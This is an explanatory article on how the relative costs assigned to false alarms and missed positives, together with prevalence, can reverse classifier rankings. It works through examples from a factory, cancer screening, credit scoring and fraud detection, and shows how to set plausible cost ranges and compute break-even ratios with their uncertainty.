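# How sensitive are model rankings to the weights placed on different errors?

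## How error costs enter a ranking

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as fraudulent and honest payments, or scans with and without a tumour. Developers, buyers and the people who run public leaderboards rank classifiers by score. Even a classifier with only two possible answers can make two kinds of error, and they seldom do equal harm. Blocking an honest payment annoys a bank's customer, but if the bank lets a fraud through, it loses the money. Combining both kinds of error into one score requires weighting one against the other, and different weights can put a different classifier first.

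Drummond and Holte (2005) explained in *Cost Curves* that the performance of a two-class model has two dimensions. It is described by a pair of numbers, so ranking models by any single score loses some information. This holds for a small decision tree and for a large language model that screens job applications.

### Outcomes, rates and thresholds

One of the two classes, usually the one the model is meant to detect, is called "positive", and the other is called "negative". A positive case is a true positive if the model labels it positive and a false negative if the model labels it negative. A negative case is a true negative if the model labels it negative and a false positive if the model labels it positive. The confusion matrix is a table that records how often each of these four outcomes occurs on a test set.

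The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive cases that the model misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that it flags. Converting these rates into a number of mistakes also requires the prevalence, which is the share of truly positive cases in the population where the model is used.

The test set often has a different mix of positive and negative examples from the one a model will meet in deployment. Drummond and Holte give the example of a public dataset of DNA sequences with equal numbers of positives and negatives, although the ratio in real DNA is about 1 to 20. They distinguish the prevalence in the training data, in the test data and in deployment, and argue that any estimate of future performance should use the prevalence in deployment.

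Most classifiers first produce a score, often a probability, and a decision threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold catches more positives and raises more false alarms. The pair of error rates that a model has at one threshold is its operating point. (Drummond and Holte use the same term for a combination of costs and class shares, which is a different thing.)

### The cost matrix and expected cost

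A cost matrix lists the cost of each combination of model output and true state. These costs need not be money; Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Elkan also requires that, for any given case, the wrong label cost more than the right one. If this fails for only one class, the best policy is to give every case the same label, so no classifier is needed.

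Suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Two entries remain, the cost of a missed positive (C_FN) and the cost of a false alarm (C_FP), and the average cost per case is

**expected cost = prevalence × FNR × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × C_FP**

Prevalence times FNR is the share of all cases that are missed positives, and C_FN is the weight on each one. The second half of the formula does the same for false alarms. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, generalizes the formula to any number of classes and decisions. Ferrer also points out that, because prevalence is a separate factor, an evaluator can measure the error rates on any available test set and then put in the prevalence expected in use. This works only if the error rates within each class stay the same when the class proportions change.

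The decisions need not match the classes one for one. A medical system might choose between surgery, sending the patient home and further tests, which adds a row to the matrix. The extra row matters when a model may decline to answer.

### The factory example

*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) describes a hypothetical factory that makes electronic components, half of them long-lasting and half short-lasting. The short-lasting ones deliver more power and go into expensive devices, while the long-lasting ones go into cheaper devices. The manager has to choose between two classifiers to sort them. The table gives the share of all components in each outcome and the net gain per component under two sets of prices.

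| True type and label | Share, A | Share, B | Gain, first set | Gain, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting, labelled long | 0.27 | 0.43 | 15 | 45 |
| Short-lasting, labelled long | 0.15 | 0.18 | −335 | −335 |
| Long-lasting, labelled short | 0.23 | 0.07 | −35 | −65 |
| Short-lasting, labelled short | 0.35 | 0.32 | 165 | 165 |

The developers recommend B. Its accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 0.75, against 0.62 for A. B also scores higher on precision, recall and three common composite scores. A scores higher only on specificity, the share of negatives it labels correctly (0.70 against 0.64, with "long-lasting" as the positive class).

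The manager distrusts the metrics and runs both classifiers for a trial period on parallel production lines. With the first set of gains, A earns

15 × 0.27 − 335 × 0.15 − 35 × 0.23 + 165 × 0.35 = 3.5

per component. The same sum for B comes to −3.5, so the classifier with the better accuracy loses money. A short-lasting component in a device that needs a long-lasting one causes severe damage, repairs and refunds, and B makes that mistake 18 times in a hundred against A's 15. B's large advantage is on the other mistake, which is cheap.

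Dyrland and colleagues' second set of gains shows that specificity isn't necessarily the right metric just because it tracks the worse error. Classifying short-lasting components correctly still matters much more than classifying long-lasting ones correctly, so the argument for specificity is as good as before. Yet B now yields 7.3 per component and A only 4.7. To rank the models, the manager needed to know how much worse one error was than the other.

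This is a rank reversal, meaning a change in which of two models ranks higher. Here, only the weights changed; the models and their mistakes stayed the same. Specialists in multi-criteria decision making usually use the term differently. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines it as a change of order after a modification that should be irrelevant, such as adding an option or a near duplicate of one. That kind of reversal points to a defect in the method, whereas a reversal after a real change in costs is what a sound method should produce.

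The numbers are invented, so the example shows that such reversals can happen but not how often. The paper does not mention that, under the first set of gains, a manager who labelled every component "short-lasting" without looking would earn 0.5 × 165 − 0.5 × 35 = 65 per component, far more than with either classifier. Ferrer recommends a check that catches this problem, which is to divide a model's expected cost by the cost of the best fixed answer. A result above 1 means that the model does worse than always giving that answer. The result is about 3.5 for A and about 3.7 for B.

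The threshold is probably the cause. Elkan shows that, when correct answers cost nothing, the best rule is to label a case positive only if its probability of being positive is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). At the factory's first prices, this threshold is 0.91, so the sorter should call a component long-lasting only if it is at least 91% likely to be. Costs therefore matter both when someone sets the threshold and when someone scores the result. The ranking of A and B compares the two models only at the thresholds they happened to have.

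### Why only the cost ratio matters

A table of gains has four entries, but most of the freedom in choosing them does not affect how the models rank.

Dyrland and colleagues conclude that multiplying every gain by the same positive number *a* and adding the same constant *b* leaves the ranking of any set of classifiers unchanged. The four shares sum to 1, so each model's average gain becomes *a* times the old average plus *b*. To illustrate this, they add 335 to each of the first gains, which gives 350, 0, 300 and 500, and treat the results as months of life for patients with one of two kinds of tumour. Patients sorted by classifier A then live 338.5 months on average and those sorted by B live 331.5, the same gap of 7 as when the gains were in money.

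If both models are tested on the same set, a different constant can also be subtracted from the gains for each class without changing the gap between the models, because both are tested on the same number of components in each class. Subtracting 15 from the gains on long-lasting components and 165 from those on short-lasting ones sets the value of a correct label to zero, the cost of a missed positive to 50 and the cost of a false alarm to 500. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 0.46 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 500 = 86.5 for A and 0.5 × 0.14 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.36 × 500 = 93.5 for B, so the gap is still 7.

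Last, divide everything by the cost of a false alarm. One number is left, the cost ratio *r*, which is the cost of one missed positive divided by the cost of one false alarm. Model A is cheaper than model B exactly when

**r × prevalence × (FNR_A − FNR_B) + (1 − prevalence) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) < 0**

The first set of gains gives a cost ratio of 50/500 = 0.10 and a left-hand side of −0.014, so A ranks first. The second gives a cost ratio of 110/500 = 0.22 and a left-hand side of +0.0052, so B ranks first. The ranking changes at a cost ratio between these two. If one model had been no worse on either error rate and better on at least one, no cost ratio could have put it second.

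Prevalence is in the same formula as the error costs and affects the ranking in the same way. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that the cost-minimising problem depends only on the ratio of prevalence times cost for one class to prevalence times cost for the other. A hospital and a screening programme could agree on the harm of each mistake and still need different models, because the disease is common among the hospital's patients and rare among the people screened.

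Subtracting a separate constant for each class is safe only when models are compared on the same cases. Elkan criticises a well-known cost matrix for German loan applicants, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. If a bank has two good and two bad applicants and approves one of each, it ends up at −4 in the cash flows that the matrix is meant to reflect. If it instead has four good applicants, approves them all and is repaid, it ends up at +4. The true difference is 8, but the matrix gives 6. Elkan's criticism is fair for comparisons between different groups of applicants, but it does not affect a ranking on shared cases. A model that sorted the first four applicants perfectly would leave the bank at +2, which is 6 better than −4, and the matrix also gives a difference of 6.

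### What a weight means

An error-cost weight sets how much one kind of error counts relative to another when errors are added up. For example, a cost ratio of 0.10 means that a missed positive counts a tenth as much as a false alarm, so a factory should accept up to ten extra missed positives to avoid one false alarm.

People often read weights instead as measures of how important a topic feels. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, examined this habit in country rankings and proved that it is inconsistent with a weighted sum. In such a sum, the ratio of two weights sets how much of one quantity makes up for the loss of one unit of the other, so it depends on the units. In their example, a loss of one percentage point of protected species is offset by 100 million euros of national income. If income is restated per head, the same trade might become one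 point against 100 euros. Even though people's views on the importance of species and money have not changed, the ratio of the weights falls from 100 million to 100.

The same problem arises with classifier scores, because weights can be applied to error counts or to error rates. Suppose prevalence is 5% and a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive. Negatives outnumber positives 19 to 1, so a percentage point of false negative rate counts only 10/19, or about half, as much as a percentage point of false positive rate. An evaluator who thinks false negatives are much more serious, and so gives their rate a weight of 10 against 1 for the false positive rate, has in effect set the cost ratio at 190.

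The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, warns against a related mistake. People who are asked to weight criteria by name give safety a very high weight because safety is important in general, even when the worst and best options barely differ on it. The guide tells analysts to ask instead how much the swing from the worst option to the best matters. For two classifiers, the corresponding question is how many more false alarms one would accept to prevent one more miss.

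### Accuracy is also a choice of weights

Ranking models by plain accuracy is also a choice of error costs, with a cost ratio of 1. Setting both error costs to 1 in the expected-cost formula gives the share of wrong answers, which is 1 minus accuracy.

That choice is very common. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), with a share above 50%. In criminal sentencing, they note, using accuracy would mean counting wrongful imprisonment exactly as much as wrongful release, which few legal systems would explicitly accept.

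Accuracy weights every error equally, but it does not weight FPR and FNR equally. At 5% prevalence, a point of FPR moves accuracy 19 times as much as a point of FNR, and a model that never flags anyone scores 95%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes, so it gives the two rates equal weight. Ferrer shows that this weights each error by the inverse of how common its true class is. At 5% prevalence, a miss therefore counts as much as 19 false alarms, though the rarity of a condition is a poor guide to the harm of missing it.

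Accuracy is a defensible metric for someone with no idea which mistake is worse. Dyrland and colleagues show that a person whose uncertainty about the gains is the same for both classes should average over the possibilities, which leads back to equal weights. A bank or a hospital usually has some idea, though, and their simulation suggests that even a rough one helps. They drew many true sets of gains at random, along with pairs of fairly good classifiers, and counted how often each metric put a pair in the wrong order. Accuracy misordered 8.7% of pairs, while using gains guessed with a typical error of 0.1, on a scale where the true values run from 0 to 1, misordered 4%. These percentages depend on how the cases were drawn and are not based on a survey of real problems. The guesses did better than the standard metrics until their typical error reached 0.15 or even 0.25, by which point they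 contained close to no information.

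## Setting a plausible range of costs

People who know an application well can seldom name a single cost ratio, but they can usually rule out most values. The first step in testing a ranking is therefore to write down the lowest and highest ratios that someone could reasonably defend for that application, and the reasons for them, before anyone looks at the models' scores.

It matters that the range is set before anyone sees a model's results, because someone who has seen them may choose a range that flatters the model. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*, a guide to one way of judging medical prediction models, describes a model that predicts the result of a cancer biopsy. Doctors typically biopsy patients whose risk is at least about 10%, and at that threshold using the model is worse than biopsying every patient. The model looks useful at thresholds between 25% and 50%, so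 a careless reader might recommend using it at those thresholds instead.

### Tracing errors to their consequences

The most direct method is to express the consequences of each outcome in one unit. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, do this for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness at 95% when the model misses a cancer, 15% when it catches one, 5% when a woman has an unnecessary operation, and 0% when doctors rightly leave a benign tumour alone.

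The harm from a missed cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 greater than from a caught one, and the harm from a false alarm is 5 greater than from a correct all-clear, so the cost ratio is 80/5 = 16. Ignoring the harm from caught cancers would give 95/5 = 19.

An evaluator can turn this into a range by varying the inputs. If the harm of an unnecessary operation could lie anywhere from 3 to 8, and the benefit of a catch anywhere from 70 to 85, the ratio of benefit to harm runs from about 9 to 28. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the operation's harm, so that is the number to research first.

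The unit counts a death and a severe complication as equal, which is itself a judgement. Deaths probably make up a larger share of the harms from missed cancers than of those from unnecessary operations, so counting deaths more heavily would push the ratio above 16. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life-years instead, which combine length and quality of life.

### Asking how many false alarms one miss is worth

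Another method is to ask people directly. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, interviewed patients and surveyed health professionals about CT colonography, a scan that screens for bowel cancer. Participants chose between a standard scan and a hypothetical enhanced one that caught 95% of cancers instead of 85% but raised more false alarms. With 10 cancers among 5,000 people screened, the enhanced scan found one more. The researchers increased its false-alarm rate to find when each participant would switch back to the standard scan. The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false alarms for the one extra cancer found.

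For polyps, growths in the bowel that may become cancerous, the median participant accepted a 15-point rise in the false positive rate for the same 10-point gain in detection. Boone and colleagues convert this to 6 false alarms per extra polyp. They apply the 15 points to all 5,000 people, although a quarter of them have polyps and cannot be false positives. Excluding that quarter gives 4.5 false alarms per extra polyp.

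When people say directly how many false alarms they would accept, their answers need checking against the consequences. Participants in one study heard that a false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy and that 1 colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. The median patient accepted 4,250 false alarms to find one more cancer, which implies 8 or 9 perforations. Some people may want that trade-off, but about a third of those who at first accepted every false alarm on offer changed their answer after the researchers showed them the harms again.

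The design of the question can matter even more. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose between screening programmes described by five numbers, including deaths, false positives and false negatives per 1,000 people. The ratios of their estimated weights imply that one false negative is as bad as roughly ten false positives, and one death as bad as 100 to 200. Even a false negative that was certain to cause a death would then be as bad as little more than 200 false positives, about a tenth of Boone and colleagues' figure. The studies differ in the cancer, the wording and the number of false positives in the options, so neither figure refutes the other. An evaluator who relies on this method should ask the question in at least two ways and expect a wide range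 of answers.

### Reading the ratio off an action threshold

Many professions already have a rule such as "operate if the risk is at least 10%". Someone who follows such a rule is indifferent at exactly that risk, *p*. The expected harm of doing nothing, *p* × C_FN, then equals the expected harm of acting, (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Rearranging gives

**cost ratio = (1 − p) / p**

Applying Elkan's threshold rule in reverse gives the relative harm of two errors from the risk at which someone would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

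| Acts when the probability reaches | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

At the top of the table, a change of one percentage point halves the ratio, and few people can say whether they would act at 1% or 2%. For rare and serious events, asking people how many false alarms they would accept is likely to work better.

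The appropriate threshold depends on the action as well as the disease. Wynants and colleagues point out that invasive surgery calls for a higher threshold than an MRI scan, and that false alarms do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay other patients' treatment. Official thresholds also conflict. In 2013, American cardiology guidelines lowered the risk at which doctors should start preventive treatment for heart disease, and a later US task force raised it. An evaluator can use two such thresholds as the ends of a range.

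*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows how to record the choice. It set a range of thresholds in advance, from 5% to 30%, for judging its model on the decision to send a sample to an expert or take more tissue. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 2.3. It also plotted thresholds up to 95%, but only for completeness.

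### The 5 to 1 ratio in the German credit data

Some datasets come with a cost ratio. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, a widely used collection of 1,000 loan applicants, "requires use of a cost matrix" and supplies one with a 5 to 1 ratio. Elkan criticised the zero point of this matrix, which is a separate issue from why the ratio should be 5.

scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial from the makers of a popular machine-learning library, explains that a bank loses less by turning away a good customer than by lending to one who defaults. That is a reason for a ratio above 1, and it would support 2 or 20 equally well. The tutorial does not derive the figure from interest rates, loan sizes or the money recovered after a default.

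A rough calculation shows how much the ratio could vary. If a bank earns 10% of a loan from a customer who repays and loses 50% of it to one who defaults, the ratio is 5. With a profit of 20% and a loss of 40%, it is 2, and with a profit of 5% and a loss of 75%, it is 15. So 5 is plausible, but no more so than other values between 2 and 15.

The cost ratio determines whether it is better to lend to everyone or refuse everyone. The dataset has 300 bad risks and 700 good ones, so refusing everyone costs 700. Lending to everyone costs 1,500 at a ratio of 5, but only 600 at a ratio of 2. On the tutorial's 250 test applicants, the model with the usual 50% threshold costs 232 and the model with a tuned threshold costs 134, which the tutorial presents as a large improvement. Refusing all 250 would cost 175, which is less than the cost of the model with the usual threshold.

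The tutorial also gives the ideal threshold as 1/5, but Elkan's rule gives 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, because 1 to 5 is the odds, not the probability. Researchers who use this dataset can keep 5 for comparison with older results, but they should also report the ranking at 2 and 15, or at other limits they can defend.

### Working from partial knowledge of costs

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a score called weighted accuracy and a procedure for setting its weight when the costs are uncertain. A correct answer counts *w* on a positive case and 1 − *w* on a negative one, where *w* = *r*/(*r* + 1) and *r* is the cost ratio. They prove that this score ranks models in the same order as total cost, provided that every miss costs the same and every false alarm costs the same.

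The procedure starts with any existing estimates of the ratio. For models that predict bankruptcy, Lombardo and colleagues cite one estimate of about 35 and another of 10 to 50, which puts *w* between 0.91 and 0.98.

If nobody can estimate the ratio, they suggest ranking a few imaginary classifiers that are simple enough to picture. In their example, 5% of cases are positive. The ranking, from worst to best, is:

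1. a classifier that flags everyone
2. one that is wrong about 60% of both classes
3. one that flags nobody
4. one that catches every positive but also flags 60% of negatives
5. one that flags no negatives but misses 60% of positives

Each comparison limits the ratio. With the cost of a false alarm set to 1, flagging nobody costs 0.05*r* per case, and catching every positive while flagging 60% of negatives costs 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Calling the former worse implies that *r* is at least 11.4. Flagging everyone costs 0.95, and being wrong about 60% of both classes costs 0.03*r* + 0.57, so calling the former worse implies that *r* is at most 12.7. (Lombardo and colleagues attribute the lower limit to a comparison of the last two classifiers, but that comparison only shows that *r* is at most 19.)

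Asking people to rank whole outcomes is a good idea because outcomes are easier to compare than abstract weights. But a range of 11.4 to 12.7 is far too precise for a few rough judgements, and it results largely from setting the error share at 60%. At 50%, the same ranking allows any ratio from 9.5 to 19. Above about 62%, no ratio fits the ranking, although Lombardo and colleagues recommend values from 50% to 75%. They also justify one comparison by saying that a classifier's output is more informative, which is not a statement about cost. A safer version would repeat the exercise with several error shares, have people rank the outcomes afresh each time, and keep the widest range. For any remaining uncertainty, Lombardo and colleagues also offer a score averaged over the possible weights.

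### Costs that differ from case to case

A bank loses more when it misses a large fraud than a small one, so the second half of the scikit-learn tutorial, on card payments, uses costs that depend on the amount. Accepting an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and accepting a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing an honest payment costs €5, and refusing a fraudulent one gains €50. Compared with the correct decision, a miss on a payment of *A* euros therefore costs *A* + 50, and a false alarm costs 0.02*A* + 5. A miss costs about 12 times as much as a false alarm for a €10 payment, 21 times for €100 and 42 times for €1,000.

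When such amounts are recorded, the evaluator should use each error's own cost and set a range only for the uncertain inputs. Here, those inputs are the €5 and the €50, which the tutorial describes as hard to define. If stopping a fraud gained nothing beyond the avoided loss, the cost ratio for a €100 payment would fall from 21 to 14.

Lombardo and colleagues tested how much error results when an evaluator uses average costs instead. In simulations of customer loss and credit scoring, average costs gave nearly the right ranking of outcomes in almost every setting. The ranking failed roughly when 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than 60% of revenue. The test was easy because the simulated classifiers made their mistakes at random. A real fraud model might be worse at spotting large frauds, and average costs would then make it look better than it is. The simulated outcomes also ranged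 from flagging nobody to flagging everybody, whereas a leaderboard often has to separate models that perform similarly.

Differences between patients raise the same problem. A missed tumour usually takes more years of life from a 40-year-old than from an 85-year-old. Dyrland and colleagues' tumour example avoids this problem by covering only patients in one age range. An evaluator can also set a separate cost range for each age group and add up the costs.

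### Different victims, refusals and hard limits

The two errors often hurt different people. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, while a wrongly refused applicant goes without a loan. In the credit model that Lombardo and colleagues use, the bank lends the money to someone else when it refuses an applicant, so a typical wrongful refusal costs it very little when defaults are rare. The refusal may still do the applicant great harm. Anyone setting a range of costs should therefore state whose losses it includes.

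Some people refuse to trade at all. In Boone and colleagues' study, 27 of 72 patients and 3 of 50 professionals still preferred the enhanced scan at 4,250 false alarms per extra cancer. Dennison and colleagues found that about two-thirds of their participants mostly chose screening whatever its harms, and estimated that this group would very probably accept even a programme with harms and no benefits. No cost ratio can describe that preference, which may reflect the reassurance people get from being tested. Leaving these people out biases the range towards those willing to trade, and giving them an infinite ratio leaves the range with no upper limit. It is best to report how many refused alongside the range from everyone else.

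A hard limit on one kind of error is better than a weight when no reduction in other errors would make up for exceeding it. The limit may come from a law, a right or a fixed capacity. Suppose a security team can investigate 200 alerts a day. A false alarm within that capacity wastes a few minutes, but once there are more alerts than the team can investigate, staff start ignoring them, and one more false alarm may hide a real attack.

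Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues warn in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* that a target for the false positive rate means little without the prevalence of attacks. Among a million events a day, a rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms. If the model catches 90% of attacks, nearly half the alerts are real when there are 1,000 attacks a day, but only about 1 in 100 is real when there are 10. A limit on the daily number of false alarms, or on their share of all alerts, is closer to what the team cares about.

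Limits are crude, however, because a model just inside the limit passes and one just outside fails, even if the difference between them is due to chance. A model also gets no credit for staying well inside the limit. A sensible way to combine limits with costs is to remove the models that clearly break the limit and rank the rest by cost.

### Ways the range goes wrong

The most common mistake is to set no range and weight both errors equally without noticing. Wynants and colleagues report that a threshold of 31% minimizes the number of wrong labels in their ovarian tumour data, where 41% of tumours were malignant. At that threshold, ADNEX correctly identifies 88% of malignant tumours and 85% of benign ones. At the 6% threshold, which follows from counting a missed cancer as 16 false alarms, it correctly identifies 98% and 61%. With that 16 to 1 weighting, the expected cost per tumour, measured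 in false alarms, is about 0.88 at the 31% threshold and 0.36 at the 6% threshold, so treating the errors as equal more than doubles it. Equal weighting can even sound like making no choice. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of drug-resistant infections, calls a 50% threshold "neutral", although it also states that this weights both errors equally.

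Counting prevalence twice is harder to spot. The expected-cost formula already multiplies by prevalence, so the cost ratio must compare one miss with one false alarm. Dyrland and colleagues warn against "scarcity bias", the belief that catching a rare class must be valuable because it is rare. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* brings prevalence into the range differently, by centring its thresholds on the observed prevalence of 67.5%, plus or minus 20 points. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios from 1.1 down to 0.14, so over most of the range a missed case of impairment counts for less than a false alarm, a weighting few people would choose for a screening tool.

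A range can also be so wide that it rules nothing out. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* plots thresholds from 0 to 95%, which correspond to cost ratios from infinity down to 1/19. Almost any two models that make different mistakes will swap ranks somewhere in that range. The study also gives results at five thresholds from 5% to 30%, which are much more useful.

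The last failure is to choose the range after seeing the scores. In *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, Naderyan Feˈli, Emamian and colleagues (2025) plotted the benefit of using each of their models alongside the benefits of treating every patient and treating none. They defined the reasonable thresholds as those between the points where the model's curve crossed the lines for these two alternatives. That range contains only the thresholds at which the model does better than both, so a test over it cannot show the model doing worse.

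### Separate ranges or a pooled one

When groups disagree, the evaluator must decide whether to merge their answers. Boone and colleagues found that patients would accept a median of 4,250 false alarms to find one extra cancer, while professionals would accept 1,250. Their pooled median of 2,250 is not typical of either group, and it depends on their decision to weight the two groups equally, which is a judgement about whose opinion should count.

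The main argument for separate ranges is that they keep the disagreement between patients and professionals visible. If the same model ranks first over both ranges, nobody needs to settle which group is right.

The argument for pooling the groups is that a hospital buys one scanner and sets one policy. With many groups, a range that covers everyone may be too wide to support a decision, and one small group with extreme views could prevent any conclusion. Estimates from a few dozen people are also unstable.

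It makes sense to keep each group's range separate until the models have been compared, because merging the ranges earlier loses information and saves almost no work. If the best model then depends on whose range is used, whoever is responsible for the decision can pool the ranges and state the weights openly.

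## Finding the cost ratio at which two models change places

An evaluator who has written down a plausible range of cost ratios can then check whether the two models change places within it. Two models with fixed thresholds change places at one cost ratio at most, which a short formula gives. But the formula uses error rates measured on a test set, and one of ordinary size can leave the estimate of that ratio very uncertain.

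### The break-even formula

In the factory example from Dyrland and colleagues, long-lasting components were the positive class, which put the cost ratios below 1. Ratios are easier to read when the miss is the worse mistake, so from here on the short-lasting components are the positives. A miss is now a short-lasting component labelled long, and a false alarm is a long-lasting one labelled short. The cost ratio changes from 0.10 to 500/50 = 10 at the first set of prices, and from 0.22 to 500/110, or about 4.5, at the second.

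In every 100 components, classifier A misses 15 and raises 23 false alarms, while B misses 18 and raises 7. Choosing A therefore avoids 3 misses but adds 16 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 16/3, or about 5.3, times as much as a false alarm. At this break-even ratio, the two models have equal expected cost.

For the general formula, set the two expected costs equal and solve for the cost ratio:

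**break-even ratio = (1 − prevalence) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) / [prevalence × (FNR_B − FNR_A)]**

At the factory, the numerator is 0.5 × (0.46 − 0.14) = 0.16 and the denominator is 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.30) = 0.03, so the break-even ratio is again 5.3. Above that ratio, the model with fewer misses ranks first, and below it the model with fewer false alarms does. A therefore ranks first at a ratio of 10, and B at 4.5. The break-even ratio also depends on prevalence. If 5% of components were short-lasting instead of 50%, the same error rates would give a ratio of about 101.

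Papers differ on which cost they put in the numerator. *Partial VOROS* (2025), which proposes a cost-aware score for classifiers, divides the cost of a false alarm by the cost of a miss, so the same break-even point would be 0.19 by its definition.

The break-even ratio can help in choosing between two models with the same accuracy. Drummond and Holte compared a decision tree with a much simpler one-question rule on Japanese credit applications, where a positive is an approved application. The two had equal error rates when 44.5% of cases were positive, which is also the share in the dataset, so they tie on accuracy there and the break-even ratio is 1. The simple rule is better if wrongly turning down a good applicant is the worse mistake, and the tree is better if wrongly approving a bad one is worse.

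### Dominance and ties

The formula sometimes gives a negative number, zero or nothing at all. In those cases no positive cost ratio makes the models change places.

| Misses | False alarms | Break-even ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has fewer | A has more | positive | A is better above the ratio, B below it |
| A has fewer | A has fewer | negative | A dominates |
| A has fewer | equal | zero | A dominates |
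| equal | A has fewer | undefined (division by zero) | A dominates |
| equal | equal | undefined (0/0) | a tie at every ratio |

Comparing the two models' pairs of error rates shows whether the weights could change the ranking, without the division. If one model is at least as good on both error rates and better on one, costs only determine how much better it is and whether either model is worth using.

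### Equal-cost lines in ROC space

The same result can be plotted in ROC space (ROC is short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection). The horizontal axis is the false positive rate and the vertical axis is the true positive rate, which equals 1 − FNR. Each operating point is a dot. A perfect model sits in the top left corner, and a model dominates any other that is directly below it, directly to its right, or both below and to the right. Classifier A is at (0.46, 0.70) and B is at (0.14, 0.64). A is higher but further to the right, so neither dominates the other.

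Moving a dot to the right adds false alarms, and moving it up removes misses. Some combinations of the two moves cancel out in cost. The dots connected by such moves form a straight line, and all of them have the same expected cost. Its slope is

**slope = (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × cost ratio)**

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett use the term iso-performance lines for lines in ROC space along which expected cost is equal. In their example, negatives outnumber positives 5 to 1. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, so a model must gain five points of true positive rate to offset one extra point of false positive rate. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, so a gain of one point in true positive rate offsets five extra points of false positive rate.

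If a line with this slope is drawn through each model's dot, the model on the higher line costs less. The two factory classifiers fall on the same line, and so cost the same, when the slope is 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19. The slope is 0.10 at the first prices, so A costs less, and 0.22 at the second, so B does.

The break-even formula compares two dots, so it applies to models at the thresholds where people will actually use them. Moving a model's threshold moves its dot and traces out a curve. When two models' curves cross and each model always uses its best threshold, the models change places at the slope of the straight line that touches both curves. Drummond and Holte explain in *What ROC Curves Can't Do (and Cost Curves Can)* that the point where the curves cross has little to do with where the models change places.

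Developers also move their thresholds when the scoring changes. *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011) describes tests in which NIST, the American standards institute, changed its cost weights to emphasize low false-alarm rates more. Many of the systems then had lower false-alarm rates. A break-even ratio calculated from operating points chosen under the old weights would have been out of date.

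### How precisely a test set fixes the number

The error rates in the factory example were assumed to be exact. If they were instead estimated from tests in which each classifier sorted a separate set of 2,000 components, 1,000 of each type, how precisely could we estimate the break-even ratio?

The weak point is the 0.03 on the bottom of the fraction. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

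0.5 × √(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,000) ≈ 0.0105

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 0.009 to 0.051. Dividing 0.16 by these limits gives break-even ratios of about 17 and 3. Even with four thousand components tested, the top of this range is more than five times the bottom, and the story's ratio of 10 lies within it.

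With 200 components per classifier, the standard error is 0.033 and the interval runs from −0.035 to 0.095. The interval contains zero, and dividing by values close to zero gives arbitrarily large ratios. It also contains negative values, which would mean that B has fewer misses and fewer false alarms, and therefore dominates.

This calculation held the 0.16 fixed, but it is also an estimate. A cleaner method tests, at each cost ratio *r*, whether the true difference in cost could be zero. In units of the cost of one false alarm, A's expected cost minus B's is 0.16 − 0.03*r*. With 2,000 components per classifier, its standard error is √(0.0096² + *r*² × 0.0105²), where 0.0096 is the standard error of the 0.16. The confidence interval for the break-even ratio consists of every *r* at which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for researchers,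 describes this method, known as Fieller's theorem. It gives 3.1 to 17.0 here, so the uncertainty in the 0.16 hardly matters. With 200 components per classifier, among positive ratios, it rules out only those below 1.5.

At the factory's first prices, A leads by 7 per component, with a margin of error of about 10. The manager in the story picked A after a trial period. If the trial had been this size, A could have come out ahead by luck.

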